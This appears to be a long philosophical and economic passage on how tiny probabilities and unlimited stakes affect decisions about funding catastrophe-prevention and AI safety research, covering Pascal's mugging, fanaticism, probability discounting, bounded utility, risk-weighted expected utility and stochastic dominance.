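Even if DiGiovanni is right, his conclusion is about an action's total consequences for everyone, however distant in time. In their case for preventing catastrophes, Shulman and Thornley count mainly Americans alive today and look ten years ahead. Unknown possibilities could upset that calculation too, but there are fewer of them, and people can check some of the predictions. Anyone who relies on this calculation has to give up the much larger stakes that come from counting every future generation.

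## Tiny probabilities and unlimited stakes

Someone who counts every future generation has to multiply enormous stakes by very small probabilities. If the stakes have an upper limit, the expected value is finite, even if she finds it hard to accept. Without a limit, the expected value can be infinite or undefined.

### The St Petersburg and Pasadena games

In the St Petersburg game, which dates from the early eighteenth century, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, she wins 2^n units. The chance of that is 1/2^n, so each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected value:

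(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

By this calculation she should pay any finite price to play, although she has a 75 percent chance of winning 4 units or less and only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning more than 1,024.

Bernoulli answered that money matters less to richer people. If utility is the logarithm of money, the game is worth only as much as getting 4 units for certain. But the expected value is infinite again if the prizes are themselves units of utility, or lives of equal value.

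Capping the prizes also removes it. If the bank can pay no more than 2^40 units (about a trillion), the game is worth 41 units. If the prizes are lives and the universe has room for 10^52 of them, Bostrom's largest estimate, the game is worth about 174 lives.

Infinite expected values also make comparisons fail. The Petrograd game always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game, so it is better, but both games have infinite expected value. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a stranger result. A player has tickets for two separate St Petersburg games. Whatever the first game pays, she would swap her winnings for another ticket to the second, but before either game starts, she has no reason to prefer the second.

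The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in 2004. The player again tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the amount at stake is 2^n/n. She wins it if n is odd and loses it if n is even. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

which adds up to about 0.69. Taking two gains before each loss gives 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, which contains the same terms but adds up to about 1.04. With a suitable order, the total can be any number at all. The rules of the game fix the prizes and their probabilities but not the order in which to add them, so the game has no expected value. Neither does any action with even a one in a million chance of leading to it. Research that could do great good or great harm would have the same defect if, for every possible effect, there were a less likely and much larger one in the opposite direction.

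### Pascal's mugging and the proportional penalty

Yudkowsky described Pascal's mugging in a 2007 blog post. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. In Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, an unarmed mugger offers Pascal a reward instead, and gets his wallet by promising him 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal gives this promise a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, his expected return is 1,000 happy days.

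Even if Pascal finds larger promises less believable and lowers his credence a little for each symbol the mugger adds, the stake grows far faster than the credence shrinks, because a few symbols can name a huge number. Yudkowsky's mugger names one with too many digits to write out, even using every atom in the universe.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a probability penalty that grows in proportion to the number of people at stake. If one person controls the fate of N others, at most about one person in N can have such control, so the prior probability that any particular person has it should be about 1/N. A promise to save a thousand times as many people is then a thousand times less likely to be true, and the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

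This limits the expected value of each offer but not their total. Suppose the chance that paying saves 2^k lives is 2^−k billionths, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The chance that paying saves anyone is then one in a billion, so paying the mugger in effect gives Pascal a one in a billion chance of playing the St Petersburg game, with lives as the prize. Each possible outcome adds a billionth of a life to the expected value, and there are infinitely many of them, so the total is infinite.

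A steeper penalty would make the sum finite. If the chances were 4^−k billionths, the total would be one billionth of a life. However, Hanson's counting argument supports only the proportional penalty. Under the steeper one, a claim's expected value falls as its stakes rise, which was also the weakness of Karnofsky's normal prior.

Yudkowsky objected that even the proportional penalty can make someone ignore overwhelming evidence. If a person starts with odds of 1 to 10^52 that her work affects 10^52 future lives, evidence that favours the claim by a trillion to one leaves the odds at 1 to 10^40. She would still have to dismiss the claim, even if her astronomy and reasoning were excellent.

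### A mugger who has read the research

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger makes his case without invoking magic. He approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and hands him papers on existential risk, which estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future. He then claims that a secret organization is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery that supplies the pub also makes vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish one in time, so Pascal's descendant can save humanity by buying him a pint.

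The descendant thinks the plague has a one in a billion chance of being real and that, if it is, the brewery story has a one in a million chance. Together these make one in a quadrillion, and

10^−15 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

He objects that humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out later anyway. That lowers the value of the pint to 0.1 lives, which still works out at £20 per life. The mugger equates 0.1 lives with 200 days, but he assumes a lifetime of 20,000 days, so the correct figure is 2,000.

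The objection is stronger than either of them realizes. In Thorstad's model with a constant risk of 20 percent, surviving this century is worth five centuries of people in expectation. With Balfour's population of a billion at a time, that is 5 billion lives, and the pint saves 0.000005 of a life. That works out to £400,000 per life, so the descendant would do better to give his £2 to a malaria charity. But if he thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the risk will soon fall to almost nothing, the pint is worth about 0.1 lives again.

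Balfour's mugger then extends the argument to everyday decisions. Driving to one grocery shop might cause a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant replies that the other shop's orange packaging might put a politician in a reckless mood, so the risks cancel out. The mugger answers that two far-fetched stories need not be equally likely. With 10^16 lives at stake, a difference of one in 10^16 in extinction risk matters as much as one life. Greaves's case for ignoring such possibilities applies only if the descendant has no reason, however slight, to think one story more likely than the other.

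### The dismal theorem

Expected values can also become infinite in ordinary economics. In 2009, Martin Weitzman, who devised the search rule for research projects, proved what he called the dismal theorem, using climate change as his main example. He asked how much consumption society should give up now to guarantee itself a little more in the future.

In a standard model, the value of an extra unit of future consumption (its marginal utility) is C^−η, where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η measures risk aversion. If C = e^−z, then z measures the severity of a disaster, and the marginal utility is e^(ηz), which grows exponentially with z. The expected value of the extra unit is finite only if the probability of severe disasters falls faster than e^(ηz) grows.

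The table uses η = 2. The thin-tailed density is a normal distribution, and the fat-tailed one falls as 1/z⁴.

| Future consumption | Marginal utility | Multiplied by thin-tailed density | Multiplied by fat-tailed density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 of today's | 55 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 1/148 of today's | 22,000 | 0.03 | 35 |
| 1/22,000 of today's | 485 million | 4 × 10^−14 | 48,500 |

With thin tails, the most extreme disasters add little to the expected marginal utility, which is about 7.4. With fat tails, each worse disaster adds more than the last, so the total is infinite. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when data are scarce. Someone who estimates the range of possible outcomes from a few observations has to allow for the true range being much wider.

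William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tails must be fat enough, marginal utility must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and society must be unable to learn about the danger and respond in time. The second condition implies that people would give up almost everything to remove even the smallest chance of zero consumption, but they don't behave like that. At $10 million per statistical life, a person would pay about $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death.

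Weitzman accepted that the infinity isn't literal and that the value people place on survival can set a limit. The answer then depends heavily on that limit. In the table, allowing consumption to fall to 1/22,000 of today's level instead of 1/148 raises the largest entry in the last column from 35 to 48,500.

Jones's model of AI risk avoids the problem because it gives each life a finite value. Hypothesis C does meet Nordhaus's third condition, since the faults appear only once they can no longer be corrected. That makes the danger worse but doesn't make the stakes infinite.

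### Beckstead and Thomas's sequence of trades

Expected-value reasoning can run into difficulty even without infinite sums. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

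| Trades | Years of life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^−22 |

Each trade multiplies her expected number of years by 9.99, so each one looks excellent. But after 10,000 trades she has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of living past that night. She can respond in three ways, all uncomfortable.

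#### Accepting every trade

If she always accepts, she is committed to fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. This is the view that for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, some finite good y is large enough that a probability p of getting y is better than getting x for certain. Expected-value reasoning implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit.

A fanatical person faces the St Petersburg problem even if she rejects expected value. Fanaticism implies that there is a prize so large that a half chance of it is better than the original ticket, another so large that a quarter chance of it is better than the first prize, and so on. A game that offers all these prizes with those probabilities is better than any prize it could pay.

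She will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilization that is nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. It could build a magnificent utopia, but if its members are fanatical, they will probably spend nearly everything searching for the infinite reward. Today the practical effect might be smaller, because helping humanity survive and flourish may be the best route to either kind of reward. But the main reason to avoid lung cancer would then, oddly, be the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value.

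#### Refusing a trade

If she refuses somewhere, there is a point at which no increase in the reward, however vast, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. One way to justify it is to say that the value of extra years has an upper limit, but such limits have strange effects too. Suppose 10^10 happy years come very close to the limit, and a coin toss decides between two outcomes:

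| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second gamble | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

She should choose the first gamble, because the extra second of misery outweighs the extra years. No tiny probability is involved here.

Another example is a raffle with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An organizer offers to change the prize so that 99 percent of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1 percent save 999. This seems clearly better. He then offers 100,000 and 998, and so on. After 1,000 changes, a win saves 10^1,003 lives 99 percent of the time and nobody otherwise. A timid person must refuse one of these offers, even though each makes the likely prize ten times as large and saves only one fewer life in the unlikely case.

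#### Giving up transitivity

Her last option is to accept each trade but still prefer the first ticket to the last. Her preferences are then circular, so the devil could profit by selling her the first ticket again.

A funder who is unsure which view is right may still have to be fanatical. If she applies expected utility to moral theories as well as to facts, then under mild conditions her overall utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one theory's utility function has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however little weight she gives that theory. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a person who reasons this way must be fanatical if she has any credence in a fanatical theory. They regard this as a possible objection to that way of handling moral uncertainty. A funder can avoid the problem by giving each worldview a fixed budget, which limits how much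 of her spending any one theory can determine.

### The arguments over fanaticism

*Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* notes that even philosophers who accept fanatical conclusions have usually done so only because expected value theory implies them. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, offers independent reasons to accept them. One of his cases is a choice between bednets that would prevent a death from malaria and speculative research on positronium, a form of matter that might support conscious minds in the extremely distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism is still worse than accepting it, because it makes choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect.

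#### Distant galaxies

Beckstead and Thomas give a version of this argument. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain n happy people with probability p, and nobody here can change that. We can choose between two projects:

- The first creates n happy people here with a tiny probability q, in a case where the distant galaxy is empty.
- The second creates N happy people here in exactly the case where the distant galaxy is full.

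Let p be a trillion times q and N a trillion times n. The second project has a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many people, so it seems obviously better. Across both galaxies, however, the first project gives a p + q chance of n people, while the second gives a p chance of n + N people. The second project then looks like one of the devil's trades, with a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize. A timid person must refuse to prefer it in at least one case of this kind.

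Separability is the natural principle that she should ignore the distant galaxy. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) shows that it leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy people matters. Let W be a St Petersburg lottery that creates w people, where w is 2, 4, 8 and so on. An extra coin toss then determines the results of two other lotteries, X and Y.

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
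|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |
| Two copies of W | 2w | 2w |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 person, a 1/4 chance of creating 3 and a 1/8 chance of creating 7. At each of these probabilities, W creates one more person, so W is better than X, and it is better than Y for the same reason. By separability, a copy of W in each galaxy must then be better than X in one and Y in the other. But the two arrangements always create the same number of people.

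A defender of fanaticism can avoid the contradiction by restricting separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and the restricted principle still supports the argument. But Russell suspects that any reason to accept the restricted principle would equally support the full one.

#### What a historian might discover

Wilkinson's other main argument involves the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. If fanaticism is false, there is a risky option that is no better than a safe one when each is considered on its own. He shows that adding enough uncertainty about how well people's lives went in the distant past can make the risky option better, because for every level of value, it is then at least as likely as the safe option to produce a total at least that good.

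Years of research could remove this uncertainty. But whatever the historians found, the risky option would once again be no better than the safe one. Someone who rejects fanaticism therefore prefers the risky option now, even though she knows she would lose that preference if she learned the truth. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell replies that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose there are two separate St Petersburg games, and the second has slightly larger prizes. The second is better than the first. But the player knows in advance that whatever prize she learns she has won from the second, it will be finite and so worth less than a ticket to the first. The principle behind Wilkinson's argument therefore counts against fanaticism. Weaker versions of it can support fanaticism when combined with other assumptions, and Russell doesn't think we should be confident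 in either side yet.

#### A permissive view

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) considers an argument based on individuals' prospects. Suppose adding 1,000 happy people to a bad world would make it better than a particular good world. Now suppose there are a million equally likely cases, and a different group of 1,000 is added to the bad world in each. The result is better than the good world in every case. If all million groups are instead added in the same case, that case has a billion extra people and the others have none. Each person's chance of existing is still one in a million, so nobody's prospects are better or worse. If the two arrangements are equally good, then the bad world with a one in a million chance of a billion extra happy people is better than the certainty of the good world.

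The argument works for any probability, but its principles contradict each other when there are infinitely many cases, so Tarsney is not convinced. He concludes that reason permits a range of attitudes to tiny probabilities and rules out only the most thorough forms of fanaticism and its opposite. He also argues that because we are so uncertain about how much good and bad the rest of the universe contains, even people who reject fanaticism should often choose the option with the highest expected value. Under a permissive view, two researchers with the same evidence can reasonably choose different projects, but a funder gets little help in choosing between them.

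### Where safety research falls

The probability of success under the devil's offers falls to 5 percent after about 3,000 trades, one in a million after about 13,800, and one in a quadrillion after about 34,500. The rewards become unrealistic much sooner. If they were lives instead of years, they would pass Bostrom's 10^52 on the 53rd trade, when the probability is still 95 percent. A person can refuse later offers because she thinks the universe can't hold the reward. This doesn't fully solve the paradox, since she should give some probability to being wrong about physics.

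A probability of 5 percent does not by itself produce any of these paradoxes. The matrix for hypothesis C has finite stakes and three possible outcomes, so its expected value of 2 is an ordinary sum. *Tiny probabilities of great value* uses a more extreme example, a choice between saving one person for certain and a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. A group deciding whether to work on C should worry more about whether the stake is really 40 and whether a year's work would solve the problem.

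A single researcher's chance of success might be around one in a million or less, as in the career that would save 640 lives in expectation. The stake is still finite, but at probabilities this small, small errors and any chance of doing harm matter a great deal. Rules that ignore small probabilities also begin to apply.

With 8 billion lives at stake, Hanson's penalty would give the researcher a prior probability of only 1 in 8 billion of saving them, so her expected benefit would be about one life. But unlike the mugger in the pub, she has evidence that she is unusually well placed, since only about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in McAleese's 2025 count.

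Pascal's mugging requires much smaller probabilities and much larger stakes. Someone who counts only the 8 billion people now alive can't be mugged, because a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving all of them is worth at most 0.000008 lives. With 10^16 future people, the same chance is worth 10 lives, and with 10^52 future people it outweighs anything else she could do.

If she sets no limit on the stakes, the problem also affects likelier hypotheses. Work on C, like every alternative, has some minuscule chance of effects far larger than 40, good or bad. If those effects follow the pattern of the Pasadena game, 0.05 × 40 is only one term in a sum that has no defined value. To conclude that working on C is worth 2, she first needs a limit on the stakes or a reason to leave out the remote possibilities.

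## Decision rules that depart from expected value

Someone who doesn't want remote possibilities to dominate her decisions can use a rule other than maximizing expected value. To compare the options, suppose there is a fourth hypothesis, D, under which the system will cause a catastrophe vastly larger than the one under C, by a mechanism that almost nobody believes in. The group gives D a credence of 10^−10, which it takes from A, and a stake of 10^12. Working on D then has an expected value of 10^−10 × 10^12 = 100, compared with 2 for C. Beckstead and Thomas showed that every rule must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, so any rule that avoids choosing D will have some other drawback.

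### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli answered the St Petersburg paradox by proposing that people treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton revived the idea in 2019 under the name "Nicolausian discounting", in which a person sets every probability below a threshold to zero and then maximizes expected value. Nicholas Smith had defended a looser version in 2014, in which every decision has a threshold, but it can vary from one decision to another.

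The group drops D and works on C if it uses Borel's threshold of one in a million, but it keeps D and still ranks it first if it uses Monton's threshold of 5 × 10^−16.

The result also depends on how the group divides up the possibilities. If it lists 100,000 equally likely ways that faults could become impossible to correct, each has a probability of 5 × 10^−7. By Borel's standard, the group should then ignore all of them, and therefore ignore C. Conversely, 100,000 separate hypotheses like D have a combined probability of 10^−5, which is large enough to count. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends Nicolausian discounting, discusses the extreme case. If a payoff could be any number between 0 and 1, each exact number has a probability of zero, so the rule seems to ignore every possible result.

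Grouping can even make the rule prefer a worse project. Suppose one project has a 1.5 in a million chance of saving 1,000 people. Another succeeds in exactly the same circumstances, but saves 1,000 people in half of them and 1,001 in the other half. The second project is at least as good in every case. But its two successful outcomes have probabilities of only 0.75 in a million each, so someone with Borel's threshold ignores both and chooses the first project. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties doesn't help, because by her calculation the projects aren't tied.

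#### Variants of the rule

Other versions avoid some of these problems. A person could ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, but *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* notes that this leads to circular preferences or other violations of dominance.

A more promising version is tail discounting, in which she ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends, for example the worst and best millionth of the total probability. Splitting an outcome into several similar ones no longer matters, because they stay next to each other in the ranking. If she ranks outcomes by how much her work achieves, success on D is alone at the top and she ignores it, but if she ranks them by how good the whole world is, she may have to count it.

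*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) examines whether discounting weakens the case for prioritizing the far future. According to the forum post *Summary*, Kosonen argues that extinction is probably not in the tails, because there is a meaningful chance of a world worse than extinction and of one better. Suppose D is a hypothesis about extinction, and the future humanity would otherwise have is also in the middle of the ranking. Preventing D then moves a probability of 10^−10 between two outcomes that both count, and the work is worth 100 again.

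Discounting can also lead a person to make plans she knows she would regret. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 million chance of a warning sign that would raise her credence in D to 1 in 1,000. If she uses Borel's threshold, she won't spend a cent today on equipment she would need to respond to the warning, even though she would pay almost anything for it if the warning came.

The threshold could apply to one researcher's probability of making the difference or, as in the earlier example of 10,000 researchers, to the whole field's. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, point out that when a donor uses such a threshold to reject work on extinction, the tiny probability is usually the chance that her own donation makes the difference. The probability of extinction may be much larger. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that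 it is hard to find a rule that undermines the case for the usual projects to protect the long-term future without also undermining the case for ordinary precautions such as seatbelts.

### Bounded utility

Instead of changing the probabilities, a person can limit the values. She still maximizes expected utility, so she can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. One suitable formula for the value of preventing a loss of x is

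u(x) = M(1 − exp(−x/M)),

where M is the upper limit. When x is much smaller than M, u(x) is almost equal to x. When x is much larger, u(x) is almost equal to M.

| Limit M | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 10^−8 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 10^−9 |

Working on D can never be worth more than 10^−10 × M, so it beats C only if M is above about 20 billion. C beats B as long as M is above about 22. A person therefore doesn't need a precise limit to choose C, because any value of M between about 22 and 20 billion leads to that choice.

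The problem appears near the limit. If M is 100, a disaster of size 400 is already 98.2 percent as bad as any disaster can be, so one of size 10^12 counts as hardly worse. A person with this utility function would prefer a 98 percent chance of the trillion-sized disaster, with a 2 percent chance of no disaster, to the certainty of the smaller one. That is a bad preference for someone responsible for preventing catastrophes. Raising the limit only moves the problem to larger disasters.

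She also has to decide what the limit applies to. If it applies to everything bad in the universe, a lot of suffering in distant galaxies would make a catastrophe on Earth matter less. If it applies only to what her own work achieves, she may make choices that are worse for the world.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the probabilities and values as they are but lets people give more weight to worse outcomes. In her theory, a person ranks the possible values from worst to best, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and calculates

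x₁ + r(P₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(P₃)(x₃ − x₂) + …,

where P₂ is the probability of getting at least x₂, P₃ is the probability of getting at least x₃, and r is a function that represents her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², she is averse to risk, because every improvement on the worst outcome counts for less than its probability.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of a trip to the beach that is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The traveller is certain of at least 2, with a 0.8 chance of at least 1 more and a 0.4 chance of another 3. The expected value is 4. With r(p) = p², the 0.8 counts as 0.64 and the 0.4 as 0.16, so the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

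#### Two quantities to be risk-averse about

The theory's recommendation for safety research depends on what a person ranks. Suppose she ranks outcomes by the difference her own work makes. Working on C has a 5 percent chance of gaining her 40 and otherwise gains her nothing. With r(p) = p², that 5 percent counts as 0.25 percent, so the work is worth only 0.1.

Now suppose she ranks outcomes by how well things go for the world. If a catastrophe has probability q and leaves a world worth 0 instead of V, the world's risk-weighted value is (1 − q)²V. Lowering q by a small amount d adds about

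2(1 − q)dV.

This is more than the ordinary expected gain, dV, whenever q is below one half. If q is 5 percent, removing one percentage point of risk counts almost twice as much as it would in an expected-value calculation. If q is 90 percent, it counts only a fifth as much, because avoiding the catastrophe is then an unlikely good outcome.

The table applies both versions to the four hypotheses, treating each stake as the loss the world suffers if that hypothesis is true and nobody works on it.

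| Work on | Expected value | Risk-averse about the world | Risk-averse about her own difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| B | 1 | 1.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 3.73 | 0.10 |
| D | 100 | 200 | 10^−8 |

Aversion to bad outcomes strengthens the case for C, but it also doubles the value of working on D, so it does not protect against fanaticism about disasters. Aversion to making no difference reverses the order and puts A first.

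The choice between D, C and A also depends on how strong the aversion is. If she cares about her own difference and r(p) = p^k, D ranks first for k below about 1.2, C between 1.2 and 1.4, and A above 1.4. With k = 1.2 she treats an even chance of a gain as a 44 percent chance, and with k = 1.4 as a 38 percent chance. Few people could say which of these describes them better.

#### Insurance and lottery tickets

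Buchak compares three charitable programmes with equal expected value. One provides a small, steady benefit, one acts as insurance by making a very bad event less likely, and one acts as a lottery ticket by making a very good event more likely. Suppose the bad event is worth −100 and the good one 100, each has a 5 percent chance, and each programme adds 1 unit of expected value. With r(p) = p², the insurance is worth 1.91, the steady benefit 1.00 and the lottery ticket 0.11.

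Preventing nuclear war is insurance in this sense, while helping people settle other planets is a lottery ticket. Someone who is attracted to risk would rank the three in the opposite order. Neither attitude would lead someone to rank the steady programme first, though an aversion to unknown probabilities can. Buchak also notes that many people are averse to risk in general but drawn to very small chances of large gains, which would make lottery tickets more attractive to them.

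#### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Preventing extinction counts as insurance only if extinction is one of the worst outcomes. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) includes a worse outcome, in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery.

| Future | Value in happy life-years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
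| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A charity can lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which makes the happy and miserable futures proportionally more likely. The happy future is 100 times as probable as the miserable one, so this adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation. With r(p) = p², however, the happy future's probability counts as 1 in 10 billion, while the miserable one's counts as about 1 in 5 million. Under this rule, the charity does harm, and a rival charity that makes extinction more likely does good.

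With Pettigrew's numbers, this reversal happens once k exceeds about 1.4. He describes someone with k = 1.5 as only moderately risk-averse. She would choose to see 36 new species of bird for certain over an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

Pettigrew thinks the conclusion about extinction might apply even to people who aren't risk-averse. He imagines eight climbers roped together at a dangerous point. Five would go on and three would turn back, and the leader can't consult them. He thinks the leader should turn back, because a person who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the wishes of the most cautious. He is undecided whether to accept the conclusion about extinction or take it as a sign that one of the premises is false.

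*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a 2024 reply, objects that our actions affect which people will exist and what their attitudes to risk will be, so we can't simply defer to those attitudes. It also argues that someone who fears a miserable future might do better to directly reduce the chance of that future. The second objection seems right, and it applies however she weights risk. In Pettigrew's model, a donor can change only the probability of extinction. If she could instead halve the chance of the miserable future, she would have a strong reason to do so whether she was risk-averse or maximized expected value.

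### The wish to have made a difference

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Greaves says that working to prevent extinction is a very bad choice for people who want to be sure of making a difference, because one person's contribution is very unlikely to decide whether humanity survives. She adds that wanting to be sure of making a difference isn't what people usually mean by risk aversion.

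This attitude may explain some common choices. Suppose a donor thinks that each of two health charities has an independent 50 percent chance of doing no good in the long run. Dividing her money between them lowers her chance of doing no good from 50 to 25 percent, so she may divide it even if one charity has a slightly higher expected value.

Greaves and colleagues argue that such preferences aren't purely benevolent. In their example, whose numbers I have changed slightly, a coin toss determines how good the world will be.

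| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Project X | 20 | 10 |
| Project Y | 10 | 30 |

Project X is certain to improve the world by 10, while Project Y improves it by 0 or 30 with equal chances. A person who is risk-averse about the difference she makes, with r(p) = p², values Y at only 7.5, so she chooses X. But X leaves the world at 10 or 20 with equal chances, while Y leaves it at 10 or 30. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose Y.

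Groups of people who weight probabilities this way can also do worse than they need to. Suppose two donors each choose between saving 1.5 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 4 or none, and exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. If each donor weights a probability p by r(p) = p², each values the gamble at 0.5² × 4 = 1 life and takes the safe option, so together they save 3. If both had gambled, they would have saved 4 for certain.

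*Better difference-making views* points out that this attitude also tends to favour doing nothing. Almost any action changes which accidents happen, even if it doesn't make them more common. Suppose a project has a sure benefit of 1, a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster of size 100 and a 1 percent chance of preventing one. Its expected value is 1, but with r(p) = p² it is worth −0.98.

A person may still want her life to have mattered, and that can be a good reason to choose a career. It is a much weaker reason for a foundation to avoid C, because it makes no difference to the people a catastrophe would kill which grant prevented it.

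### Stochastic dominance

Project Y is better than X by stochastic dominance, a principle that nearly everyone accepts. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. This principle is much weaker than expected-value reasoning because it leaves some options unranked. Taken alone, work on A has a 70 percent chance of achieving at least 1 unit and work on C has only a 5 percent chance, but only C has any chance of achieving 40. Neither dominates the other, so the principle allows either choice.

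Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that the principle of stochastic dominance is stronger than it looks once we include uncertainty about the value our choice doesn't affect. He compares this with saving for retirement. A young investor cares about her total wealth at 65, which depends on her other assets as well as on the fund she chooses now. Similarly, someone who cares about the total value in the world is very uncertain how much there will be, whatever she does.

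Let t be any level of total value. Working on C lifts the total to t, when it would otherwise have fallen short, if C is true and the rest of the world is within 40 units below t. Working on A does so if A is true and the rest of the world is within 1 unit below t. If the background is independent of which hypothesis is true, C is therefore at least as good as A at every level when

0.05 × P ≥ 0.70 × P

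for every t. The first of these two background probabilities must be at least 14 times the second. If the background is spread widely and fairly evenly, it is about 40 times the second, so C dominates.

The distribution must also have thick enough tails. With a normal distribution, the condition fails at very low t, where nearly all the probability below t lies close to t. With a distribution whose density halves every 16 units on either side of a peak, C dominates both A and B. A person who accepts only stochastic dominance must then choose C over either of them, as if she were maximizing expected value.

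D requires far more background uncertainty. Its credence is 500 million times smaller than C's, so the background must be at least 500 million times as likely to lie within 10^12 units below t as within 40. Since no probability can exceed 1, the background can have at most a 2-in-a-billion chance of lying in any given 40-unit interval, so it must span at least 20 billion units. If D had a probability of 10^−20 and a stake of 10^22, its expected value would still be 100, but the background would have to span at least 2 × 10^20 units. If the background spans less than the required minimum, choosing either C or D is permissible.

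This fits the common intuition that extreme long shots are optional, but some long shots are still required. If one unit is a thousand lives, 20 billion units is 20 trillion lives, and someone who doesn't know whether other galaxies are inhabited could easily be that uncertain. It is also strange that the right choice of research depends on how much she knows about other galaxies, as in Wilkinson's Indus Valley example. When neither option dominates, she can't use the principle to choose between them.

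Tarsney's result also limits how much risk aversion about the world can change the choice. Buchak accepts that with enough background uncertainty of the right kind, even a risk-averse person should choose the charity with the higher expected value, because her theory respects stochastic dominance. But the uncertainty would have to be on the scale of 10^18 happy life-years to remove Pettigrew's reversal.

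### How these rules reorder causes

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which Laura Duffy wrote for the research organization Rethink Priorities in October 2023, estimates how such rules affect whether to favor work on existential and other catastrophic risks or projects in global health and animal welfare. It models a "conservative" project on catastrophic risk and a "risky" one that has a higher expected value but is more likely to have no effect or backfire. In the model, the benefits of each last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

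The table gives results in powers of ten per $1,000. A score of 3 means a benefit of at least 1,000 units, and −3 means a harm of at least 1,000. A unit is roughly a year of healthy human life. The rules weight these units differently, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to bad outcomes and unknown probabilities |
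|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, long-lasting | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative, shorter | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Malaria nets keep the same score under every rule, while the risky long-lasting project falls from first place to last under two of them. The negative scores must come from the chance of backfiring, because a project that could only help or do nothing would never score below zero, however averse a person was to making no difference. The conservative projects still score well when probabilities are unknown because they are unlikely to do harm.

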